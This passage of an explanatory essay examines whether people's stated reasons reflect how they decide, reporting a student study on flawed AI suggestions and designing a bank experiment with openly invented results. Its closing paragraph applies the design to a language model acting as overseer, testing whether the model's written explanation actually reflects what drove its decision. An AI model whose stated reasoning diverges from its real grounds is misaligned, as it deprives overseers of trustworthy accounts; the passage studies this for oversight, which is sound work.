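In other cases, asking for reasons improves decisions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment with 129 students who had each drafted a data analysis proposal. GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for revising it. The researchers had designed four to be flawed, including one that cited made-up references and one that recommended irrelevant data. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, but only about half had to justify each decision in writing.

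| Suggestions | Accepted without justification | Accepted with written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

Requiring students to write reasons reduced their acceptance of flawed suggestions without detectably reducing their acceptance of sound ones. Yet many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected all four with the same words, "Not really necessary". Having to write something may have made them read more carefully, even when their comments revealed little about how they decided.

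Asking people for reasons can change how they decide, which complicates any test of a stated reason. Tao and colleagues could not compare the two groups' reasons, because only one group had written any. The students who wrote reasons were also deciding more carefully than students normally might. Judges kept closer to the law when they had to write their reasons first, and fixing hiring criteria in advance seemed to change whom people chose. A study of stated reasons should therefore include a group that makes the same decisions without giving reasons.

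### A minimal study of oversight

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a chart that emphasizes income changes how its reviewers decide or only the reasons they write. It could randomly vary three things: whether a reviewer sees the chart, whether the application lists a higher or lower income, and whether the reviewer has to give a reason. Each application would come with the same AI recommendation in every condition. If the recommendation changed with income, reviewers who were only following the AI could appear to respond to income.

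After each decision, reviewers would choose a loan amount. Reviewers in the groups that give reasons would write a reason in their own words before seeing any list of factors, because a list could suggest an answer. The people who classify these reasons should not know which reviewers saw the chart.

The average approval rate could be misleading. In these invented results, it is the same whether the chart gives income more weight in decisions or only gives reviewers a reason to write down:

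| | Cite income | Approve with higher income | Approve with lower income | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | 25% | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Chart, if income gains weight | 55% | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Chart, if reviewers only borrow the reason | 55% | 64% | 58% | 61% |

Comparing how much approval depends on income with and without the chart can show whether the chart changed how reviewers decide or only the reasons they state. Without the chart, the higher income raises approval by 6 points. That effect grows to 22 points if the chart leads reviewers to give income more weight, but stays at 6 if they only take their stated reason from it. An 80% chance of detecting the 16-point increase would require about 285 decisions for each of the four combinations of chart and income, or about 1,140 in total, if each decision came from a different reviewer. Detecting an increase half as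 large would require four times as many.

The groups that give no reasons would roughly double the total. They would show whether asking for reasons had changed the approvals or made them depend more on income. The bank would also need an equivalence test, and probably a larger sample, to claim that the chart left average approval unchanged.

Even a clear result would describe reviewers only as a group, so a particular reviewer who cited low income might still have refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode. To investigate that, the bank would need her decisions on many files in which income and postcode varied separately.

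If the overseer is a language model, the bank can use the same design and run each application many times. It can also add the reasoning the model wrote when it had the chart to the prompt without the chart, to see how much of the chart's effect passes through the text. The bank should save the model's full input at each stage, including any earlier reasoning, so it can tell whether an omitted reason was still in the input when the model wrote its explanation.
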